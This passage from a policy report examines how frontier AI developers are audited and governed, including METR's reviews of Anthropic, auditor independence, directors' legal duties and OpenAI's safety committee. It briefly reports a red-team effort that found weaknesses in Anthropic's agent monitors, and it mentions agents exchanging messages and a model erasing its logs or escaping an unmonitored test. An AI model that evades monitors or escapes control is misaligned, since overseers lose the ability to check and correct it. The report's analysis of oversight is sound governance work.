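| What should it cover? | Models, systems, governance or a combination | A combination, so that an audit at one level can catch a failure at another |
| What may auditors see? | Structural information (organisation charts, board minutes); procedural (procedures, system documents); operational (interviews, incident records); technical (weights, logs, test results) | Access under safeguards in place of flat refusals, and weaker conclusions where technical access is impossible |
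| Who does the work? | Employees, an outside firm, or both | A chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists |
| How often? | Yearly, every three or six months, after a particular event, or continuously | Yearly for governance and stable systems, more often for the fastest-changing risks, and automated checks for systems |

The chief audit executive, who heads the internal audit team, ranks the company's risks, uses the ranking to propose an audit plan for the coming year and asks the board to approve it. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter. An AI developer probably needs to review it at least that often. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks in which criminals used its model. By November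 it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have underestimated the threat by November.

An audit's value depends largely on what the auditor can access. Auditors give reasonable assurance when they have enough evidence to conclude that a control works, and limited assurance when, roughly, they saw nothing to suggest it fails. An auditor who reads only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but finding out whether staff use it requires interviewing them and reading incident records. At Boeing, audits relating to the 737 MAX revealed that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

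Technical information is the hardest to share, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. A company can let auditors work in a sealed environment, or in short sessions that it monitors. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, this kind of limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company cannot allow even that, Gomez's team recommends that the auditors give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

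Employees know the company best and can see secrets without taking them outside. But outsiders may doubt their impartiality, and an auditor recruited from a safety team may end up checking controls they helped build. A cooling-off period can reduce this risk. An outside firm can start quickly and knows how to run an audit, but it has to learn the technology, and the company must trust it with a lot of sensitive material. Combining the two lets the company keep its most sensitive files with the chief audit executive while outside specialists handle the rest. As the British bank Monzo grew, it moved from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a shared arrangement, and then to a largely in-house one by 2024.

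Audits should be frequent enough to keep findings current without exhausting staff. The paper puts the interval between a developer's major releases at about 110 days, so an auditor who tested models once a year would miss two out of three. But full audits require weeks of interviews and document requests, which take safety researchers away from other work. When something unexpected happens, auditors can run a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software that continuously checks logs and access rights would take less of everyone's time, but it would also need to be audited.

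The recommendations are sensible, though they rest on experience in other industries. The paper has no data on how an internal audit team has performed at an AI developer. Its preference for a mixed team also assumes that a company can find a chief audit executive who understands both auditing and frontier models, which very few people do.

### The external auditor's job

The White House accord asks for an external auditor in addition to the internal team. A firm hired for both roles would be assessing its own work. American law has barred the financial auditors of listed companies from filling both roles since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor large consulting fees. The act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, who set the fee as well. An AI developer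 could adopt this rule now, which would prevent a chief executive who disliked a finding from replacing the people who made it.

The auditor also needs a right to see evidence, preferably one that the company cannot narrow once the work has begun. Anthropic has published the most detailed terms so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it has given up the power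 to block a report altogether, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

An audit report may go to managers, the board, a supervisor or the public. The board needs the full version, including security weaknesses that nobody should publish. A supervisor would want the full version too, but the accord requires only that the board committee receive it.

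The level of assurance an auditor gives should depend on the claim being audited. An auditor with good access could probably give reasonable assurance that a company ran a test on time and on the right model, but no one could honestly give the same assurance that the model is safe, because experts still disagree about what the tests show.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to manipulate the review. In March 2026, it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026). The same month, according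 to METR, one of its staff finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This was closer to an audit of systems than the written reviews were, because the tester attacked the controls directly instead of relying on Anthropic's description of them.

The reviews became more critical in May. Anthropic's February risk report had included a section on automated research, the danger that AI will speed up AI development faster than people can manage. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people judge such things badly. METR also thought the argument did not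 account for the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do the research entirely by itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, led to two METR reviews based on very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They found the report "far from adequate" for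 confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This review may catch errors, but it cannot count as outside review, especially on whether Claude can be trusted.

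The second review, on automated research, came out on 5 November alongside a much larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the review. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

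The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI.

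METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

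### What the redactions hid

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November findings, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

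Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they cannot check how METR filled them. This matters more because METR explains that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Two careful people could read the full file and disagree, but the public has only METR's interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

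METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public sentence may have been defensible, but it left out the company's doubts, which nobody outside Anthropic would have known about without someone to compare the two versions.

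Confidential evidence is normal in auditing. Investors never see a financial auditor's working papers, but the law sets the auditor's duties, a public body inspects audit firms, and investors can sue a negligent one. METR's readers have to rely on its reputation and the table of redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report. A supervisor would read such reports more regularly, and the EU's AI Office could probably request this one now if it needed it to assess compliance.

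These reviews were also voluntary. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but it indeed cannot order a new test, delay a model or insist on staying. Still, the prospect of showing records to an outsider can improve a company's own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth hacking incident while assembling test records for METR.

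Finally, the reviews covered the quality of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Whether Anthropic had crossed an early-warning threshold is close to a compliance question, because the company's policy attaches consequences to the answer. But METR did not check, promise by promise, whether Anthropic had followed the frameworks that California and Europe require. An external auditor under the accord might have to do that as well.

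### The accord's deadlines for auditors

The timetable that Stan reported gives the signatories until 31 December to hire such an auditor but sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord does not name any auditors.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how long thorough work takes. An auditor who began on 1 January and took as long would finish on 19 March. The federal task force's review period ends in mid-February, so officials may settle on a policy before they have a thorough audit to learn from. They could ask for interim findings, but the accord gives them no right to any.

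The auditors also lack an agreed standard, and may end up checking each company against the minimum standards it writes for itself. In that case, the company with the vaguest standards would have the easiest audit, and a clean report on Meta would mean something different from a clean report on Google. For the first round, the auditors could at least publish the questions they asked and the evidence they saw, so readers could tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

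Finding qualified people is harder still. METR's investigation took about 27 weeks of one person's time and covered one kind of risk. If each of the six companies needed five such reviews a year, the work would occupy about 18 full-time experts. Even that small number would be hard to recruit, because they must understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them, who earn far more. METR is growing. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. If METR's methods fail to detect a risk, several companies and at least one supervisor may miss it too.

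Large accounting and consulting firms could fill much of the gap in audits of systems and governance, where their existing skills apply. Hiring them to audit procedures and a specialist to assess the science would make better use of both, as long as one of them takes responsibility for the overall conclusion.

### Who should write the standards and check them

Three proposals would give auditors a firmer basis for their work. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes an independent board to write standards for frontier developers and separate auditors to verify compliance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, is funded by them and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Ball would have the government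 license private bodies to certify developers.

| | Standards board | FINRA-style body | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | A board of full-time experts | The body, under a federal supervisor | Each verifier, under government oversight |
| Who checks developers | Separate auditors | The body | The verifier that the developer chooses |
| Why developers would take part | Regulators or investors require it | Voluntary at first, later a condition of selling in the US | Protection from some lawsuits |

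Gadinis takes his model from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for a quarter of a century it worked like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. A new board replaced it in 2001. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and took their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. Gadinis thinks this design suits AI because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so a federal AI regulator would serve whoever was president.

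He also notes that California has moved to register inspectors, and asks what standards they are supposed to apply. He is right to ask, but his history gives some reason for caution. The accounting committee took 28 years to become independent, and did so because a powerful regulator withheld something it wanted. AI developers are not yet under such pressure. Accountants had also been measuring profits and debts for centuries before anyone wrote an international standard. A standards board for AI could start with procedures, such as how long before release a company must finish its tests, and set thresholds for danger when the science improves.

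A FINRA-style body could act sooner, because it would do the testing itself. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The White House was considering a version of the idea in July, and in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. These plans focus on testing models before release. Such a body would probably not have found the open network connection in Anthropic's tests, or measured the speed of the company's research, unless its remit also covered what companies do internally.

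The Council on Foreign Relations article also notes that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models, and that a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. It adds that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. METR, with much less to steal, had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers took a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

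Ball's licensed verifiers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Competition is useful while nobody knows the best way to audit a developer, because the government can compare several approaches. But it also lets developers choose the most lenient verifier, and the promise of protection from lawsuits gives them a reason to do so. Ball includes safeguards against verifiers lowering their standards to win business, but these can work only if the licensing office has staff who can recognise a bad audit. The government would therefore need some of the scarce expertise that the scheme was meant to get from the verifiers.

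These proposals can be combined. A standards board would set what Ball's verifiers must check, which would make it harder for them to compete by demanding less of developers. Combining the proposals would also correct a weakness of the FINRA model, in which the body that writes the rules also judges compliance, and so has an interest in finding that its rules work.

### Whether a paid auditor can be independent

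An auditor who relies on a client for income has a reason to please it. The standard example is the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. Many mortgage securities with top ratings later failed. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluation. It also warns that the public members of a FINRA-style board may drift towards the industry's view as their interests change, even if they outnumber the industry's representatives.

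METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still depends on Anthropic for access and uses the company's models for free. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated a client's employee would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks similar rules might disqualify METR altogether.

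METR's published work partly answers this. METR wrote in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, in October that its methods might miss a serious danger, and in November that it might have crossed its own warning threshold. An auditor eager to please would have been gentler. But Anthropic chose to invite criticism, so this record reveals little about how METR, or any other auditor, would fare at a developer that wanted a clean report and could end the contract.

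Those who favour industry funding argue that the alternatives are also open to industry influence. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory body whose board would give every member company a seat and also include independent directors approved by a government agency. Industry funding would let the body pay market wages, which government salary rules don't allow agencies to pay. The article accepts that companies might capture the body, but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would give government and outsiders a defined role. The argument about wages is strong, because few people can do the work. The argument about lobbying is weaker, because a captured auditor can do harm that a lobbyist can't, since supervisors may stop checking a company once the auditor has certified it.

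The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that only neutral funders should pay for the rules that define "safe" and "tested", while companies should pay for shared testing equipment. A public office could collect a fee from every large developer and choose the auditors itself, so that no auditor would owe its contract to the company it examined. New York's new office will divide its costs among developers in this way, but it would need clearer authority to use the money to appoint auditors. The office could also move auditors between companies every few years, before they grew too close to the people they were checking. However, there are so few qualified auditors that this rotation would be difficult to sustain, and some auditors would be examining companies where they used to work.

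## The board's safety committee and directors' duties

Under the White House accord, auditors report to an independent board committee, so the value of their work depends on what directors do with it. Directors usually work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they oversee. Under government supervision, they also receive letters from officials and findings from auditors, and laws such as SB 53 make some safety practices compulsory. After an accident, directors who had received such letters or findings will struggle to argue that they did not know of the problem.

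### The duty of oversight

Most large American developers are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe the company. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* traces the duty of oversight to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The court said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting information to them. It also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, and Caremark's directors paid nothing.

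In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million because its staff did not report suspicious transactions. AmSouth's directors won because they had made a real effort to set up a reporting system, even though it failed. The bank had a compliance department, trained its employees and reported regularly to the board on money laundering.

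The court also treated a breach of this duty as a form of disloyalty. Many corporate charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not let a charter protect them from paying damages for acting in bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about an ice cream maker, may be the most important case on directors' duties for AI developers. In 2015 listeria in products from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. Its managers had food-safety procedures, and government inspectors visited its plants. According to the shareholders' complaint, however, the board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Inspectors had found problems for years, but the board's minutes contained no discussion of them.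 The court let the suit go ahead, holding that a board must make its own good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business and that managers' compliance with food regulations was no substitute. The parties later settled for $60 million.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors both for having no system to monitor safety and for ignoring the warning from the first crash. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the first crash, and that the directors then treated the crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The court had to assume these allegations were true when deciding whether the case could proceed. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation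 safety.

Officers have a similar duty within their own areas. According to Stanford Law School, a 2023 decision about McDonald's requires them to try in good faith to gather information and to pass serious warnings up to the board. A developer's head of safety who learned that a model was erasing its own logs and told no director could be held personally liable.

### Why most claims fail

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. Before they can question witnesses, they must usually convince a judge that most of the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. They also need specific facts that suggest bad faith; a disaster or a careless board is not enough. Much of their evidence comes from board minutes and the papers directors received, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect if they have a proper purpose. In the Blue Bell case, the shareholders' evidence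 was that the minutes recorded no discussion of listeria.

A board can fall well short without being liable, as a suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds shows. Hackers had used the company's updates to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not pleaded facts showing bad faith. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law. Stanford Law School advises a company's lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance matter, because a claim is weaker when the record shows directors treating AI safety as a question of efficiency.

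If a model broke into another company's systems, the resulting case could resemble SolarWinds or Boeing. No court has yet decided whether AI safety is as central to a developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's, although it is hard to see what would be more central at OpenAI or Anthropic. SB 53 strengthens the argument because it makes the company's safety framework legally binding, so the board should monitor compliance with that law. A missed report to California would not by itself show bad faith, but a board that had never put the framework on its agenda would look much like Blue Bell's.

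The duty puts safety on the board's agenda but does little to ensure that directors discuss it well. Directors who discuss the framework every quarter and accept weak tests in good faith would probably not be liable. Any damages go to the company, not to the people its model harmed, so a suit works best when the company has also lost money.

### How a warning gets onto the record

Auditors' findings have already helped shareholders in court. The audit committee of Kandi, which makes parts for electric vehicles, received warnings for years about dealings with insiders and weak financial reporting. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the court did not accept that having an audit committee was a defence when the committee had not followed up on the warnings. A subsidiary of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and AmerisourceBergen's board disregarded years of warnings,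 including a Department of Justice subpoena. The company paid $885 million in penalties, and the court let the claim against its directors proceed.

Meta, one of the accord's signatories, has been through a similar dispute. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2019 the commission fined it $5 billion for violating the order. Shareholders sued, arguing that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors had let the violations happen. The case settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial, so no court decided whether the directors were liable. The order still helped the shareholders, because it had put the board on notice years earlier about which practices to watch.

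A letter from an AI supervisor could become evidence that directors knew about a safety problem and failed to follow up. Suppose the EU's AI Office writes to a developer in January that its monitors do not cover internal hacking tests, and asks for a correction by April. The general counsel sends the letter to the safety committee, whose minutes record a plan, the person responsible and the deadline. In April the directors learn that half the tests still run without monitors. If they ask why, demand interim protection and set a new date, they have probably met their duty even if something later goes wrong. But if the minutes never mention the letter again and a model escapes from an unmonitored test in June, shareholders can use the letter and the date the directors received it as evidence against them.

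If the general counsel never forwards a government supervisor's critical letter to the board, the directors can truthfully say they didn't ignore it. Shareholders would then ask why the board had no rule requiring such letters to reach it. The safety committee's charter can include one, for example by requiring managers to send the board any supervisor's criticism and any serious audit finding within three days. SB 53 already requires protected employees' reports to reach the board.

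A warning carries more weight if it is specific. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the federal task force told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Directors could learn little about their own company from this warning. In October, METR found that Anthropic's risk report was "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment, which is a particular weakness that a board can ask managers to fix.

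Directors may respond to this exposure by preferring not to know. Lawyers can make minutes too brief to reveal anything, or ask auditors to deliver bad news by telephone. These practices are riskier than they look, because a thin record suggests that the board had no system of oversight. An auditor should still insist on putting serious findings in writing.

### Companies incorporated in Texas

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas has since made it harder to sue directors. A 2025 statute, which covers listed companies and others that opt in, presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Shareholders must overcome this presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law.

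Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before they sue on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted such a requirement in 2025. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of stock. A claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors, which rested on the board's lack of a system for monitoring food safety, would have little chance in Texas. A supervisor's letter could matter more there than in Delaware, because it could help show that a later violation was knowing. The Texas statute does not protect the company itself from penalties under California or New York law.

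### OpenAI's committee and its terms

OpenAI has the best-documented safety committee of any AI developer. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, its four members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. OpenAI then gave the committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

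The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the change. The memorandum that California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, and the list of commitments in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), largely agree on the committee's position:

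- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives the same information as its directors.
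- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' returns.
- The company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

The California memorandum also gives the state some of a supervisor's access. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. A San Francisco court can settle disputes. But the memorandum does not let officials test models or attend the committee's meetings. The attorneys general are also the main outsiders who can hold the nonprofit's directors to its mission, because a charity has no shareholders. Delaware's attorney general represents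 the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the business. Some evidence that it has used them came in May 2026, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He added that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that managers had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee requested the delays. Those details matter because a week's delay to finish a test would be much weaker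 evidence of control than a refusal to release a finished product.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for the committee. Its authority covers model development as well as releases, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told it about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, the California attorney general is also investigating.

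The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, filled that position on 9 September and joined the safety committee. The California text refers to a "current" director, which could mean that an existing member should have left the company's board, but Delaware's version requires only two separate directors. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

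In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective. After this statement, his fellow directors would find it hard to claim they had not been warned about the risk.

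### Designing a safety committee

A developer setting up a committee has to decide who counts as independent. The New York Stock Exchange's test excludes recent employees, as well as executives of companies whose business with the listed company exceeds the greater of $1 million or 2% of their own revenue. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could buy up to $400 million of AI services a year from a developer, and the bank's head would still pass. OpenAI's terms let the company's board decide who is independent. Not For Private Gain objects that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A stricter rule would ban all current business ties and investments in the sector. This would shrink the pool of candidates, many of whom have worked for a developer, so the rule should probably allow past employment after a gap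 of some years, which would admit Christiano, who left OpenAI's staff in 2021.

The smaller pool matters because the committee needs members who can tell a good test from a weak one. A company can appoint one expert, fill most of the seats with experts or rely on outside advisers. One expert is easy to find, but the other members may defer to that person. A committee of only AI researchers might miss legal or security problems. Two technical members, which OpenAI now has in Kolter and Christiano, seem a reasonable minimum because they can disagree in front of the others.

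The charter sets out what the committee may examine and what managers must bring to it. Limiting it to major releases saves time but misses models in internal use. A broader charter that covers training, internal use, security and incidents can draw directors into managers' work. OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives its committee an approval right nor its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether a large training run needs the committee's consent.

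Part-time directors also need somebody to read test results for them. Borrowing the company's staff is cheapest, but those people depend on the managers whose work they would be questioning. The committee could instead have a budget to hire experts when it needs them, as American law requires for the audit committees of listed companies, or it could employ a few analysts permanently. Salaries for three or four analysts would be trivial compared with the cost of training a model. The bigger drawbacks are that busy researchers would get duplicate requests and a few more people would know the company's secrets. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff for overseeing the company. The nonprofit's board could fix this itself, because it has the final say in disputes over resources, but most of its members would be making demands on a company they also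 direct.

Auditors may speak less freely in front of the managers they have examined. The committee can hear them with managers present, hold a private session at each meeting or let them call the chair at any time. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet their auditors separately from management. Managers can't correct an auditor's mistake during a private session, so the committee should let them respond afterwards.

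Such sessions would be particularly useful at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A private meeting would let the committee hear what the public report has to leave out. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the committee should receive those findings as well.

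How often a committee needs to meet depends on how fast problems develop. Not For Private Gain dates the first messages between OpenAI's agents to 12 May, the crash of an internal server to 4 July and the resumption of tests to 7 July. A committee on the familiar quarterly schedule, meeting in early May and early August, would have missed all of these. Monthly meetings, plus an emergency call within a day of any serious incident, would have given it several chances to intervene. But they would demand much more of directors who have other jobs, and a committee that meets constantly may start managing the company.

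A safety committee may have the power to advise, to delay a model's release until the full board decides, or to block the release on its own. OpenAI's committee began as an adviser and can now block a release. A committee that only advises cannot cause a mistaken delay, but managers under commercial pressure can ignore its advice. A committee that can act alone may cost the company months of revenue because three or four people misread a test. Managers can also weaken a veto by sending the evidence the night before a launch, when a delay would be most expensive. Requiring them to send the committee the main test results two weeks before any release would make its power easier to use.

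### What the other signatories have announced

The accord's other five signatories have said less about their boards. The December commitments Stan lists include only an aim to convene a board committee by the end of January. A company could achieve that with a single meeting of directors who have no budget, expert or veto.

Anthropic sends its risk reports to the whole board, so more directors see each one, but no small group has the specific job of questioning it. To settle a shareholder suit over antitrust violations, Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. That committee could take on AI safety, although it may need members with different skills.

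Meta has the most relevant experience. Its 2019 settlement with the FTC required an independent privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the board can remove the committee's members. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter. This is close to the arrangement described in the accord, except that a government order made Meta's compulsory. Meta could copy the design for AI safety, and so could Nvidia and SpaceX, whose main public promise on AI safety is the December commitment.

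The companies may yet agree on a common design for their safety committees. Mascellino reports that the accord also commits them to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A shared minimum would make it harder for a company to claim that it complies when its committee only listens to presentations.

### The Federal Reserve's benchmark

Bank supervisors have spent longer considering what a good board does. In February 2021 the Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. The guidance, which does not have the force of law, describes five attributes of an effective board. The following table applies them to a developer and to what the public knows about OpenAI.

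| An effective board | At an AI developer | OpenAI's public record |
|---|---|---|
| Sets clear and consistent direction on strategy and risk | The board approves danger thresholds and says when competition may change them | The committee can stop a model that the thresholds allow, but in September the company's Preparedness Framework still did not mention this power |
| Tells senior managers what information it needs | The committee lists the incidents and test results that must reach it | The chair receives what the company's directors receive; nobody has said whether the committee heard of the agents' traffic in May |
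| Holds senior managers accountable | Directors consider safety when they set pay and review the chief executive | Directors may consider only the mission on safety matters; any consequences for managers are not public |
| Supports independent risk management and internal audit | The committee protects these teams' budgets and leaders | *OpenAI Report Card* says the company dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident |
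| Has capable members and a suitable structure | Technical experts sit on the committee, with staff to support them | Two technical experts serve on the committee; no dedicated staff are known |

OpenAI does best on the committee's powers and membership, areas that the attorneys general negotiated or that changed after the incident. It is weakest, or least open, on support for safety teams and the flow of information. Powers are easier to write into an agreement, but the committee can use them only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

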